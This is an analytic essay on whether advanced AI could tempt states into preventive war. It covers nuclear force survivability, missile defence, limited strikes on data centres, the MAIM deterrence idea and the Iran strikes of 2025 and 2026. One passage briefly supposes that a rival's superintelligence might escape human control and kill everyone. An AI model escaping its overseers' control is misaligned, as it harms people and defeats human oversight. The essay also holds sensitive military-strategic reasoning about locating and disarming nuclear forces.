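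With stakes this large, d depends almost entirely on whether anyone can still expand into space after the war. If a war destroyed everything on Earth but spared colonies that could go on to settle the solar system, it would destroy about a billionth of the prize. If the same war happened before anyone had left Earth, and the survivors never regained the ability to leave, it would destroy nearly all of the prize. A war might instead only delay settlement. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, an 83-year delay would destroy about 8 percent of the prize.

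Once states have spread across the solar system, a single war might never again destroy most of what they own. Suppose a state's industry is spread evenly over 1,000 sites and a war would destroy 50 of them. The state would lose 5 percent of its industry, and the basic formula gives a tolerable shift of about 5 points. But an attacker that can reach only 50 of the 1,000 sites has not conquered its opponent. Dispersal makes war less destructive and victory less likely, so it lowers both the shift that peace could survive and the shift that a lead in technology would produce.

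### Losses that growth does not repair

Economic growth can replace destroyed factories, but it can't replace the people killed. A population that lost half its people and then grew by 1 percent a year would need about 70 years to return to its original size, however fast robots rebuilt the cities.

Some governments may value their citizens' lives less once machines do most of the work. Binder observes that states have always needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has supported political accountability. A ruler whose revenue and army came from machines could lose many citizens without losing much power. War would harm people as much as ever, but that harm might deter such a ruler less than it deters governments today.

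Leaders are also mortal, and few plan for the next thousand years. A leader who cares only about their time in office, and has a 10 percent chance of losing power each year, would value the whole future of a flat economy at about ten years of output. A war costing ten years of output would wipe out all of that value. Fast growth weakens this argument. If output doubled every year, next year's output would be worth 1.8 times as much to the leader as this year's, even after accounting for the chance of losing office.

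The strongest objection to the argument for war is that extra wealth may matter less and less as a state grows richer. Suppose the world economy grows a thousandfold while one state's share falls from half to 1 percent. That state would still be twenty times richer than today. If it fought and won everything, it might be up to two thousand times richer. If its government rates the first outcome at 95 out of 100, the second at 100, and defeat at zero, a war at even odds is worth at most 50. The government would do better to accept the 1 percent unless it saw more than a 47 percent chance that its rival would take that too.

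Binder estimates that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. Rendall and colleagues accept that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. But governments also want security and status, which growth does not make more plentiful because they depend on how a state compares with others. A state that would be content with 1 percent of a vast economy might still fight if it did not trust whoever held the other 99 percent.

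Even for a government that values each additional unit of wealth as much as the last, the stakes do not outgrow every loss that war could cause. A 10 percent chance that war ends in human extinction reduces the expected prize by a tenth, whether the prize is one country's income or the whole solar system. By the basic formula, this offsets a shift in power of 11 percentage points, and a one in three chance would offset any shift between evenly matched states. Losing a city or a decade matters less as the stakes grow, but the loss from extinction grows in proportion to them.

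The risk of extinction can also be a reason to attack, because a rival's superintelligence might escape human control and kill everyone. A state that thought this more likely than a fatal war might attack to prevent it. But the danger threatens the rising state too. If both states believed in it, they would have a common reason to stop building superintelligence, which they lack when competing over shares of wealth.

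The claim that the stakes will outgrow any cost of war is closest to true when the declining state is certain that its rival will soon be able to take everything without serious damage. A patient government would then accept almost any war it had a chance of winning. But if the declining state could still destroy a quarter of the prize in a later war, its rival would have reason to leave it a quarter instead of fighting. A war today that destroyed half the prize, at even odds, would also leave the declining state a quarter on average, so it would be no better than peace.

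## Whether nuclear forces could be found, destroyed or intercepted

Fearon and Pimpale disagree about whether enough of a state's nuclear weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways an attacker could prevent retaliation. It could destroy the weapons before launch, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot the missiles down in flight.

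### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest targets because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks most of the radiation that radar and cameras use. Sound travels further, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

Pimpale's plan starts with using satellites to find submarines. In some conditions a moving submarine leaves a faint wake on the surface, which satellite radar can detect by day or night and through cloud. Lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light, could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, which includes typical patrol depths, but only in clear weather. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028.

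A satellite's sighting of a submarine soon goes out of date. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres after one hour and 11,000 after six. Pimpale accepts that satellites would give only temporary positions and that underwater drones would have to track submarines continuously. AI would help, since these drones are hard to operate without a human pilot. But Winter-Levy points out that most underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, so watching even part of an ocean would take an enormous number.

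Drones or fixed sensors could instead wait where submarines have to pass. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives the example of the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which Russian submarines cross to reach the open Atlantic. The United States used this geography from the 1960s to the 1980s, when Soviet submarines were noisier and it was good at tracking them. Russia and China can respond by keeping their submarines close to home, behind their own sensors and warships. Satellites could still observe those waters, but drones would have to enter them and survive to follow a submarine. A submarine can also go deeper, wait for cloud, or release decoys that play recordings of its noise.

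An attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time. If six were at sea and it had a 95 percent chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying all six would be about 74 percent. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast may not hold if AI speeds up research as much as Pimpale expects, but no public evidence so far shows that any navy can track a rival's whole fleet.

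### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large lorries, which can hide in tunnels and under bridges and move at night or under cloud. AI seems better suited to finding these lorries than to searching at sea. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so a program could learn to recognise them from the many photographs. Pimpale's radar satellites would cover land as well as sea, and drones could watch roads continuously.

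A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 10 kilometres after ten minutes, and within 30 kilometres after half an hour. The area an attacker has to bombard grows with the square of that distance, so doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area. Winter-Levy therefore counts faster driving as a useful defence, although it makes accidents more likely. Lalwani adds netting over roads, decoy vehicles and, in a war, attacks on surveillance satellites. A state with inferior AI could use most of these defences.

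Mobility protects launchers only once they have left their bases. Pimpale notes that states can disperse mobile launchers when they go on high alert, so a surprise attack in calm times might catch many at known locations. A declining state planning a preventive war could choose to attack at such a time, but a state acting in a crisis probably could not.

### Whether better computing can defeat hiding

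To locate nuclear forces, an AI would have to combine sonar, radar, photographs and intercepted messages into a single picture. Edward Geist of RAND argues that parts of this task may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that even an extremely advanced AI could not finish it in time. Winter-Levy, who reports the argument, is not sure he would go that far.

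Tracking identical launchers through a series of satellite photographs is plausibly difficult. Suppose satellites photograph 20 launchers, then photograph them again after they have all moved. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the first sightings with the second. A computer can find the best match between two sets of sightings without trying every possibility. For three or more sets, no known method both guarantees the best match and stays fast as the number of sightings grows.

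This defence is weaker than it looked a few years ago. Pimpale cites AI discoveries in mathematics and physics as a sign that engineering will follow, and since 2025 AI systems have also settled famous open questions in the theory of computing, including some about how hard problems are to solve. A government would be unwise to stake its deterrent on nobody finding a better algorithm. An attacker also needs only good enough answers about a few hundred real vehicles, which do not move at random, rather than a method that works in every case.

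However, better algorithms cannot recover information that the sensors never collected. If netting covers a road and the launcher beneath it emits nothing, no amount of computing applied to pictures of the netting will reveal where the launcher is. If a decoy looks the same as a launcher to every available sensor, even the best program can only guess which is which. Geist's point about the difficulty of the calculation may not hold, but Lalwani describes another part of Geist's argument that seems stronger, which is that a defender can use AI to plan its deceptions.

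Suppose 200 launchers are hidden among 100,000 similar lorries, and an AI system recognises every launcher but also mistakes 1 percent of the lorries for launchers. The attacker then has about 1,200 targets to hit. If a better system cuts the error rate to 0.1 percent, the number of targets falls to about 300. The defender can bring it back to 1,200 by building 900 convincing decoys.

Armed forces have started preparing for this contest. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes Chinese troops learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an opponent's systems. The RAND commentary *Military Deception* (2019) suggested that a state could also add false marks to its genuine signals, so that an opponent would never collect clean examples to learn from.

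*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a larger RAND study that Geist co-authored, examines hiding and finding as one of four contests that AI could change. Burdette and colleagues call their assessment preliminary, but advise the American armed forces to use AI for deception as well as for fielding forces in large numbers, decentralising command and resisting cyberattack. The study covers warfare in general, and conventional forces can survive some losses to a better finder. The contest favours the hider more when the forces are nuclear, because a state that fails to hide nine out of ten of its weapons may still have enough left to deter an attack.

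### Silos and launch on warning

Finding silos does not require AI, because they do not move. An accurate submarine-launched warhead already has about a 90 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo, according to the Belfer Center figures given earlier. Aiming two such warheads at each silo would destroy 99 percent of the silos, if the warheads failed independently of each other.

The main protection for silos is therefore to launch the missiles before the attacking warheads arrive. A land-based missile takes somewhat less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale thinks a submarine that got within 2,000 kilometres of its target could cut this to ten minutes by firing on a low, flat path, though silos deep inland may be out of reach. He doubts that AI could hack a rival's warning systems outright. But he thinks tools like Anthropic's model Mythos, which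 is good at finding weaknesses in software, might delay a warning or make officers distrust it.

Making officers distrust their instruments could backfire, because a government whose warning systems fail in a crisis may conclude that an attack has begun. Relying on fast launches is also dangerous when the instruments are wrong. In 1983 a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles, and war may have been avoided only because the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that an AI trained to recognise a nuclear attack would have to learn from simulations, because there are hardly any real examples.

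### Command systems

The American network for detecting an attack and transmitting launch orders has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts, but it would not help much against a bunker 700 metres underground, because the attacker may already know where it is and the bunker could survive a direct hit.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and the hardest to assess. An attacker would probably need to stay inside the enemy's network for a long time, and discovery could set off the crisis the attacker was preparing for. The attacker also could not test its software on the real network. A successful intrusion might only delay the order to fire, but that would still help if it gave the attacker time to destroy more silos and launchers.

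Some states have arranged for retaliation without a working chain of command. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to pass on launch authority if the leadership stopped responding, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. An attacker therefore could not rely on cutting communications to prevent retaliation by a submarine whose crew already has its instructions.

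### Missile defence and Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile defence against every kind of missile attack, including one by Russia or China. The first stage is planned to be much narrower. General Michael Guetlein, who is in charge, said in September that it would concentrate on surprise attacks against the country's leaders and attacks by "rogue" states, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). This stage will mostly connect existing equipment and should be ready in 2028. The second stage, due by 2035, depends on newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

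Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May that a system matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years. The programme's funding is also uncertain. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the programme is still spending nearly $25 billion from a 2025 law, and that the Pentagon asked for almost all of its 2027 money through another one-off bill. Senate appropriators objected in November and proposed about $9.8 billion in regular funding instead. Guetlein had warned in August that the dispute put the whole programme at risk.

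The most expensive part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit. Twelve companies passed a first round of ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests will start in 2027. According to Aviation Week, Guetlein told Congress in April that the Pentagon will not produce the interceptors if they are unaffordable or cannot be built in sufficient numbers.

Interceptors in orbit would hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases its warheads. The missile is bright then and has no decoys around it. But the burn lasts only a few minutes, and most of the interceptors will be over other parts of the Earth. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) uses the distance each interceptor can fly before the burn ends to calculate how many a defender needs.

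The table below uses a simplified version of their model. It assumes interceptors that fly at 6 kilometres a second and are spread evenly around the globe, and it ignores the size of the launch area. The defender needs time to detect the launch and choose an interceptor. Lair and colleagues consider 45 seconds a generous estimate for present methods, and 15 seconds possible only with a technical breakthrough and heavy automation. AI could help achieve the shorter time.

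| Missile | Burn time | Interceptors in orbit per missile, with a 45-second delay | With a 15-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18, an old Russian liquid-fuel missile | about 250 seconds | 110 | 80 |
| Topol, a Russian solid-fuel missile | 186 seconds | 230 | 150 |
| A possible fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 1,490 | 620 |

Faster decisions cut the number needed by a quarter to a half, or more. But if an attacker replaced its SS-18s with fast-burning missiles, the number needed would rise almost eightfold, even with the quicker defence. A 15-second delay also leaves no time for a person to decide, so the system might fire at a peaceful space launch.

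To get one shot at each missile, the defender needs this many interceptors for every missile fired at the same time from the same region. The defender must also replace satellites as they fall out of orbit. CBO estimates that 7,800 interceptors could engage only ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*.

The interceptors account for about 60 percent of CBO's total, or roughly $92 million for each one kept in orbit for twenty years. Pimpale's price was $200,000. Part of the difference comes from research and replacements, which CBO includes, but the tenfold saving he expects from AI would bring CBO's figure down only to about $9 million. Even at his price, the interceptors needed to counter one more fast-burning missile would cost about $124 million. A rival that could build the missile for less would spend less than the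 defender.

Intercepting warheads later, as they coast through space, gives the defender more time but brings back the problem of decoys. MIT physicists writing in Defense One (2026) argue that shooting at every warhead and decoy would require vastly more interceptors in orbit. AI might learn to tell warheads from decoys, but a rival can hide what its decoys look like or alter its missile tests to mislead observers.

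An attacker can also avoid the defence. Some missiles now manoeuvre in flight, which makes their paths hard to predict. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles to a coastal city, although outside experts disagree about how close it is to service. A state could also smuggle a bomb into the enemy's country before a war. Torpedoes and smuggled bombs would be too slow to be useful against silos, but they can deter just as well as faster weapons because they could still destroy a city, even if it took a few days longer.

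Missile defence can still be dangerous when combined with a first strike. A system that can engage ten missiles would do little against an attack by 300, but an attacker that had already destroyed 297 on the ground would have only three left to stop. If the defence had an 80 percent chance of stopping each missile, it would stop all three about half the time. This gives Russia and China reason to worry about such a defence, even though it could never protect the United States from their full arsenals. The defence would not help much, however, if a submarine survived and fired more than ten missiles at once.

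### An attack that nobody can rehearse

Suppose a state has 300 nuclear missiles with one warhead each, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each missile. On average three would survive, enough to destroy three cities. If each missile's survival is independent of the others', the attacker has about a 5 percent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 percent, it would need a 99.96 percent chance against each missile. Adding missiles makes this harder, and states may well add them. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, Russia and China all want larger deployed arsenals, and that the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

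But the failures may not be independent. A tracking method might work perfectly unless the rival has found a way to fool it, and there might be a 1 percent chance that it has. An attack using this method would also destroy 99 percent of the missiles on average, but it would leave either none or all 300. A government deciding whether to attack would see a 1 percent chance of failure, which is below the limit of about 1.3 percent calculated earlier for keeping the average loss at 2 percent of the prize. An attack that destroys 99 percent of missiles on average can therefore be hopeless if each missile's survival is independent, but tempting if the missiles all survive or are all destroyed together.

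The attacker cannot test a disarming strike well enough to know how reliable it is. To show with 95 percent confidence that the strike fails less than 1.3 percent of the time, it would need about 230 complete rehearsals without a failure, and it cannot carry out even one against the real target. Winter-Levy and Lalwani put great weight on this problem, and it is one of Fearon's reasons for doubting that AGI could produce a reliable disarming strike. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a claim that an AI system had located all of China's weapons with certainty.

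The objection is weaker for finding the weapons than for destroying them. A navy can follow a rival's submarines for years in peacetime and check its predictions against the ports they return to, as long as the rival doesn't notice. It might eventually have good evidence that it could locate them all on an ordinary day. But it still wouldn't know how the submarines would behave in a crisis, whether hundreds of warheads would arrive in the right order, or whether the rival was saving its best decoys for a war.

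Some strategists also argue that a first strike need not destroy every enemy weapon to be useful. American policy has long aimed at damage limitation, which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible so that the country loses, say, two cities instead of twenty. Most academics who study deterrence reply that losing even a few cities would outweigh anything a government could gain.

The theory of preventive war gives some support to the policy. If losing a city were as bad as losing 2 percent of the prize, losing two would offset a power shift of only about 4 percentage points, while losing twenty would offset any shift between evenly matched states. A government that believed it would soon lose its independence might rationally accept losing two cities but not twenty. The 2 percent figure is arbitrary and leaves out the people killed, so this doesn't show that most governments would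 accept losing even two. Still, it does show that a disarming capability can be dangerous even if it is imperfect.

### A temporary opening

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that deterrence will probably survive, because an attacker must do everything at once while the defender only has to keep a few weapons safe. Like Goldstein and Salib, they worry that the steps states take to protect their forces would make an accidental war more likely. They make an exception for very fast progress in AI, since deterrence would then depend on whether one state could turn a breakthrough into a military advantage before the other adapted.

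The theory of preventive war suggests that even a brief ability to disarm a rival could be more dangerous than a permanent one. Suppose the two states divide a prize of 100. For one year, a new tracking method gives the first state a 90 percent chance of disarming the second. A successful attack would destroy 5 percent of the prize, and a failed one would leave the first state with nothing. By the next year, the second state will have adapted, each state will have an even chance of winning a war, and any war will destroy half the prize.

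The first state can expect 85.5 if it attacks now. If it waits, it can expect at most 75, because the second state could later expect 25 from war and would accept no less in a settlement. A patient first state therefore prefers to attack, even though the long-run balance is very secure. If it expected only an even split of 50 later, an attack would be worthwhile with any chance of success above about 53 percent. A government that feared national destruction more than it wanted the prize would require much better odds, but it would still have less reason to wait than if the opportunity to attack were permanent.

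A state that thinks its nuclear forces will soon become vulnerable is also tempted to attack before that happens, and it may do so even if it is wrong. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, and Miles Brundage argues that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks its deterrent is about to fail.

How long an opening lasts depends on what creates it. A rival can see a missile shield being built or hundreds of satellites being launched, and has years to respond. Golden Dome's schedule gives Russia and China until 2035. Better software for analysing images that a state already collects would be invisible from outside, as Winter-Levy points out, so a rival might not know that it needed to adapt. This kind of secret lead probably creates the greatest danger of an attack by the state that has it. The rival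 would not be frightened into attacking first, however, unless it found out about the lead.

History is somewhat reassuring. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and did not use them to disarm it, partly because American leaders did not want to start another war or expect the public to accept one. The United States later had an advantage in tracking Soviet submarines for about two decades and again did not attack, though this advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible. But in both cases, the American government did not expect the Soviet Union to gain a decisive strategic advantage once its own advantage ended.

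### Evidence that would tell the two views apart

Flight tests of orbital interceptors, starting in 2027, should give the first solid evidence of what they cost. If companies can keep an interceptor in orbit for a few hundred thousand dollars instead of tens of millions, Pimpale's forecast will look much stronger. It would be stronger still if the interceptors could hit fast-burning missiles, not just slow ones launched at a time and place the defenders knew in advance. If Guetlein cancels the interceptors because they cost too much, that would support Fearon, at least until AI makes them cheaper.

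Tests of detection should also be realistic. Finding old submarines or undisguised lorries is easy for an AI system, so exercises in which the hiding side knows how the system works and has a few months to respond would be far more informative. If the searching side still kept winning, the case that second-strike forces are secure would be much weaker. Armed forces will keep most of these results secret, but some of their decisions will be visible. Missile submarines take years to build and must stay hidden for decades, so a navy that keeps ordering them presumably still believes that they can hide, even from its own best sensors.

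*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a state confident in its second-strike force has little reason to take risks with AI in its nuclear systems. If Russia or China automated part of the decision to launch, began keeping more launchers on the road in peacetime, or gave junior commanders the authority to fire, that would suggest it was losing this confidence. It would be a warning sign, but not proof, that its forces had become easier to destroy, because governments can overestimate or underestimate how vulnerable their forces are.

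## Whether a preventive attack could be kept small

Even if submarines keep every nuclear arsenal safe, a declining state might try to stop its rival's rise with a computer virus or a few air strikes, hoping that the rival would not respond with nuclear weapons. The state would then weigh the power shift against the damage from the small attack plus the risk that it grows into a large war.

### The expected cost of a small attack

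Suppose a limited attack destroys a share a of the prize if it stays limited. With probability q it escalates into a war that destroys a share w. The expected cost is

e = (1−q)a + qw.

If the attack destroys 1 percent when it stays contained, but has a 10 percent chance of escalating into a war that destroys 40 percent, the expected destruction e is 4.9 percent. Escalation accounts for 4 of the 4.9 points, so the attacker's estimate of that risk affects e far more than the accuracy of its bombs does.

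A war certain to destroy 40 percent would offset any shift in power between evenly matched states. An expected loss of 4.9 percent offsets a shift of only about 5 points, by the basic formula. A government that could choose only between peace and all-out war would therefore keep the peace, but it might attack if its generals offered it a smaller attack.

The basic formula treats the attack as a single contest for the whole prize. A strike on data centres settles much less, because the rival can rebuild. Suppose the shift would cost the declining state a share S of the disputed income every year, starting now. An attack has a chance s of working, and if it works it postpones this loss by L years. It is worthwhile only if

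s · S · (1−δᴸ) > e.

The table shows how large S must be if the attack is sure to work and the discount factor δ is 0.98. The last column describes the same attack with no risk of escalation.

| Delay the attack achieves | Loss that justifies an attack costing 4.9% | Loss that justifies an attack costing 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | No loss is large enough | 25% of the income |
| 5 years | 51% | 10% |
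| 10 years | 27% | 5.5% |
| 20 years | 15% | 3% |
| Permanent | 4.9% | 1% |

A state equal to its rival today has half of the income and cannot lose more than that. Even if it would lose all of it by waiting, it should not attack to gain five years if it sees a 10 percent risk of escalation. If the attack has only an even chance of working, every figure in the table doubles.

If every attack has the same drawbacks for the attacker and delays the rival by the same amount, attacking again each time the rival recovers, even indefinitely, is worthwhile only if a single attack would be. Repeated attacks also increase the overall risk of a large war, to about 65 percent for ten attacks that each have an independent 10 percent risk of escalating into one.

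A delay is worth much more to an attacker that can use it to overtake its rival. If China set American AI back by two years, it would turn the seven-month American lead that Pimpale estimates into a 17-month lead of its own. If the first state to build superintelligence gained a decisive strategic advantage, that lead could decide which country gained it. The obvious American reply would be to attack Chinese data centres. If both countries lost the same share of their computing and rebuilt at the same speed, the United States would still be seven months ahead, so an attacker can overtake only a rival that cannot reply in kind.

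### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the leading AI powers already live under the threat of preventive attacks. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, they argue, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by corrupting its training runs through cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing. Each state would foresee this and hold back. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that the targets of sabotage could include power supplies as well as data centres.

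If AGI-armed states had an agreement, easy and reliable sabotage would let them punish a member that broke it. The threat of sabotage would also give a rising state a reason to limit its own growth, and if the threat worked, nobody would have to carry it out. Chadefaux thought states should be able to agree to such limits.

*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the strategy, proposes that states keep this arrangement stable by telling each other in advance how they would escalate, building AI infrastructure far from cities, and letting rivals see into their data centres. Remote sites would reduce the deaths from an attack, and clear signals should make escalation less likely. But the same measures would also reduce the expected losses from attacking a rival that had broken no agreement and was only growing faster. If they cut the risk of escalation in the example from 10 to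 2 percent, e would fall from 4.9 to about 1.8 percent. The smallest loss of income that would justify an attack that gained ten years would then fall from more than a quarter to a tenth.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates several objections that he and two colleagues had raised earlier. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted could also block their attack, so the threat might fail in the case it was meant for. Meanwhile the two governments would be in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", each increasingly suspicious of the other.

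The sabotage least likely to start a war is also the least likely to change the balance of power. A saboteur could spoil one training run without hitting hundreds of targets, but developers save copies of a partly trained model at regular intervals. Unless the corruption went unnoticed for a long time, they could usually return to the last good copy and lose only days or weeks. Delaying them by years would require destroying a great deal of hardware, and Mazarr's objection about the number of targets would then fully apply.

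The missing threshold is a harder problem for MAIM. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and unevenly, with large gains in some fields and slow ones in others, so no single month's progress would justify a war. This is less reassuring than he suggests, because a declining state may also attack over a slow shift, as in the fifteen-year example. But gradual progress would make it hard for two governments to agree on what counts as a bid for monopoly, and a punishment deters only if both sides know what would trigger it.

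Mazarr also thinks the Cold War analogy is backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither superpower could destroy the other's forces in a first strike. MAIM depends on AI projects remaining easy to attack, which gives each state a reason to attack first.

### What CNAS recommends

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Several news outlets presented it as a call to prepare for bombing China. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions."

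The executive summary of CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that officials rehearse a scenario to work out when and how Washington might try to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and diplomatic channels with China. The summary does not mention strikes on data centres, but Stokes does treat strikes as an option for officials to examine, and wants officials to weigh the risk of a general war. He proposes studying the decision before a crisis forces it, and does not recommend an attack.

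According to Wilkins, Stokes thinks a state that has fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. In the formula, this means a low q. It does not determine L, and a low risk of escalation does not make an attack worthwhile if the victim recovers within weeks.

CNAS gives two other reasons for caution. First, AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance, because the state would still have to apply it to tasks where it was worth the cost, and that might sometimes prove unworkable. A government that assumed otherwise would overestimate what it stood to lose by waiting. Second, AGI might emerge with no clearly observable moment of arrival, so Washington might not know whether China was close to AGI or already had it.

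The report advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft would reduce the power shift without destroying anything, so it could be an alternative to an attack. Theft would work poorly if the lead came mainly from having more chips and power stations, which a spy cannot copy.

### Osirak

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest historical evidence. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make plutonium for weapons. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and all the Israeli aircraft returned. The United Nations Security Council condemned Israel. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate. Judged by a and q alone, the raid went about as well as a preventive attack could.

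The Osirak raid's effect on Iraq's weapons programme is much less clear. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the raid. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein's government began a secret effort to enrich uranium, with far more money and staff, at sites that foreign intelligence services mostly failed to find. The effort had made substantial progress by 1991, but defeat in the Gulf War and years of intrusive inspections then ended it.

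Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq would have sought weapons anyway, and that without it Saddam Hussein might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can know what would have happened without the raid. Still, Osirak highlights that an attack can change how hard the victim tries, which the formula for delay leaves out. Suppose a rival's programme needs ten more years, and an attack sets it back by three. If the rival then doubles its effort and works twice as fast, it finishes in six and a half years instead of ten.

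Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor turned out better for the attacker. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the attack for years, which made it easier for Syria to avoid retaliating, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. A single building that a country has bought from abroad or built with foreign help is about the best target for a preventive attack.

### Iran in June 2025

Iran's programme was larger, more dispersed and partly under a mountain. On 13 June 2025 Israel bombed its facilities and killed nuclear scientists and senior commanders. American bombers joined the attack on 22 June, dropping their heaviest conventional bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. Iran responded to the American strikes by firing missiles at a base in Qatar. It gave warning first, and nobody there was killed. A ceasefire followed two days after the American strikes.

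The war between Israel and Iran was much bloodier. Iranian authorities counted more than a thousand dead in Iran, and Iranian missiles killed around thirty people in Israel. But the war lasted only twelve days, and for the United States it was close to the ideal of a small attack that doesn't escalate.

American agencies disagreed about what the strikes had achieved. An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that they had delayed the programme by months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, most of the way to weapons grade. Afterwards, the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer verify where it was. A two-year delay is in the worst row of the table above. A delay that short can justify an attack only if the attacker expects to lose a great deal by waiting and sees almost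 no danger to itself.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire. They had other quarrels with Iran besides its nuclear programme, but evidently neither government thought the first attack had solved the problem.

### The war of 2026

The second attack was not small. It struck Iran's military and senior leaders, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones, according to *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026). A government whose leaders are being killed has little reason to limit its retaliation, because restraint no longer keeps it safe.

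Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Such speed is useful in a preventive attack because it gives the other side less time to disperse or hide what the attacker wants to destroy.

One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part,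 if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Whoever was responsible, the pace of strikes alone makes such disasters more likely. If 99.9 percent of the targets on a list are correct, a force that strikes 1,000 a day will hit about one wrong target a day. In a war against a nuclear power, a mistake like the one at Minab could turn a limited attack into a larger one, because the victim's government would face enormous pressure to respond and might not believe it was an accident. So AI may reduce a by making strikes faster and more precise, but raise q by increasing their number.

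Iran also hit targets that its attackers had not brought into the war. On 1 March its drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain (Brookings, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, 2026). Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a list of dozens more belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American firms.

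These strikes support one part of the MAIM argument. A country under heavy bombardment, with no advanced air force, could still hit physical AI infrastructure with drones. But the strikes did not come close to halting American AI development. They also landed in countries other than the two that had attacked Iran, which shows that the victim of a limited attack can spread the war to other countries.

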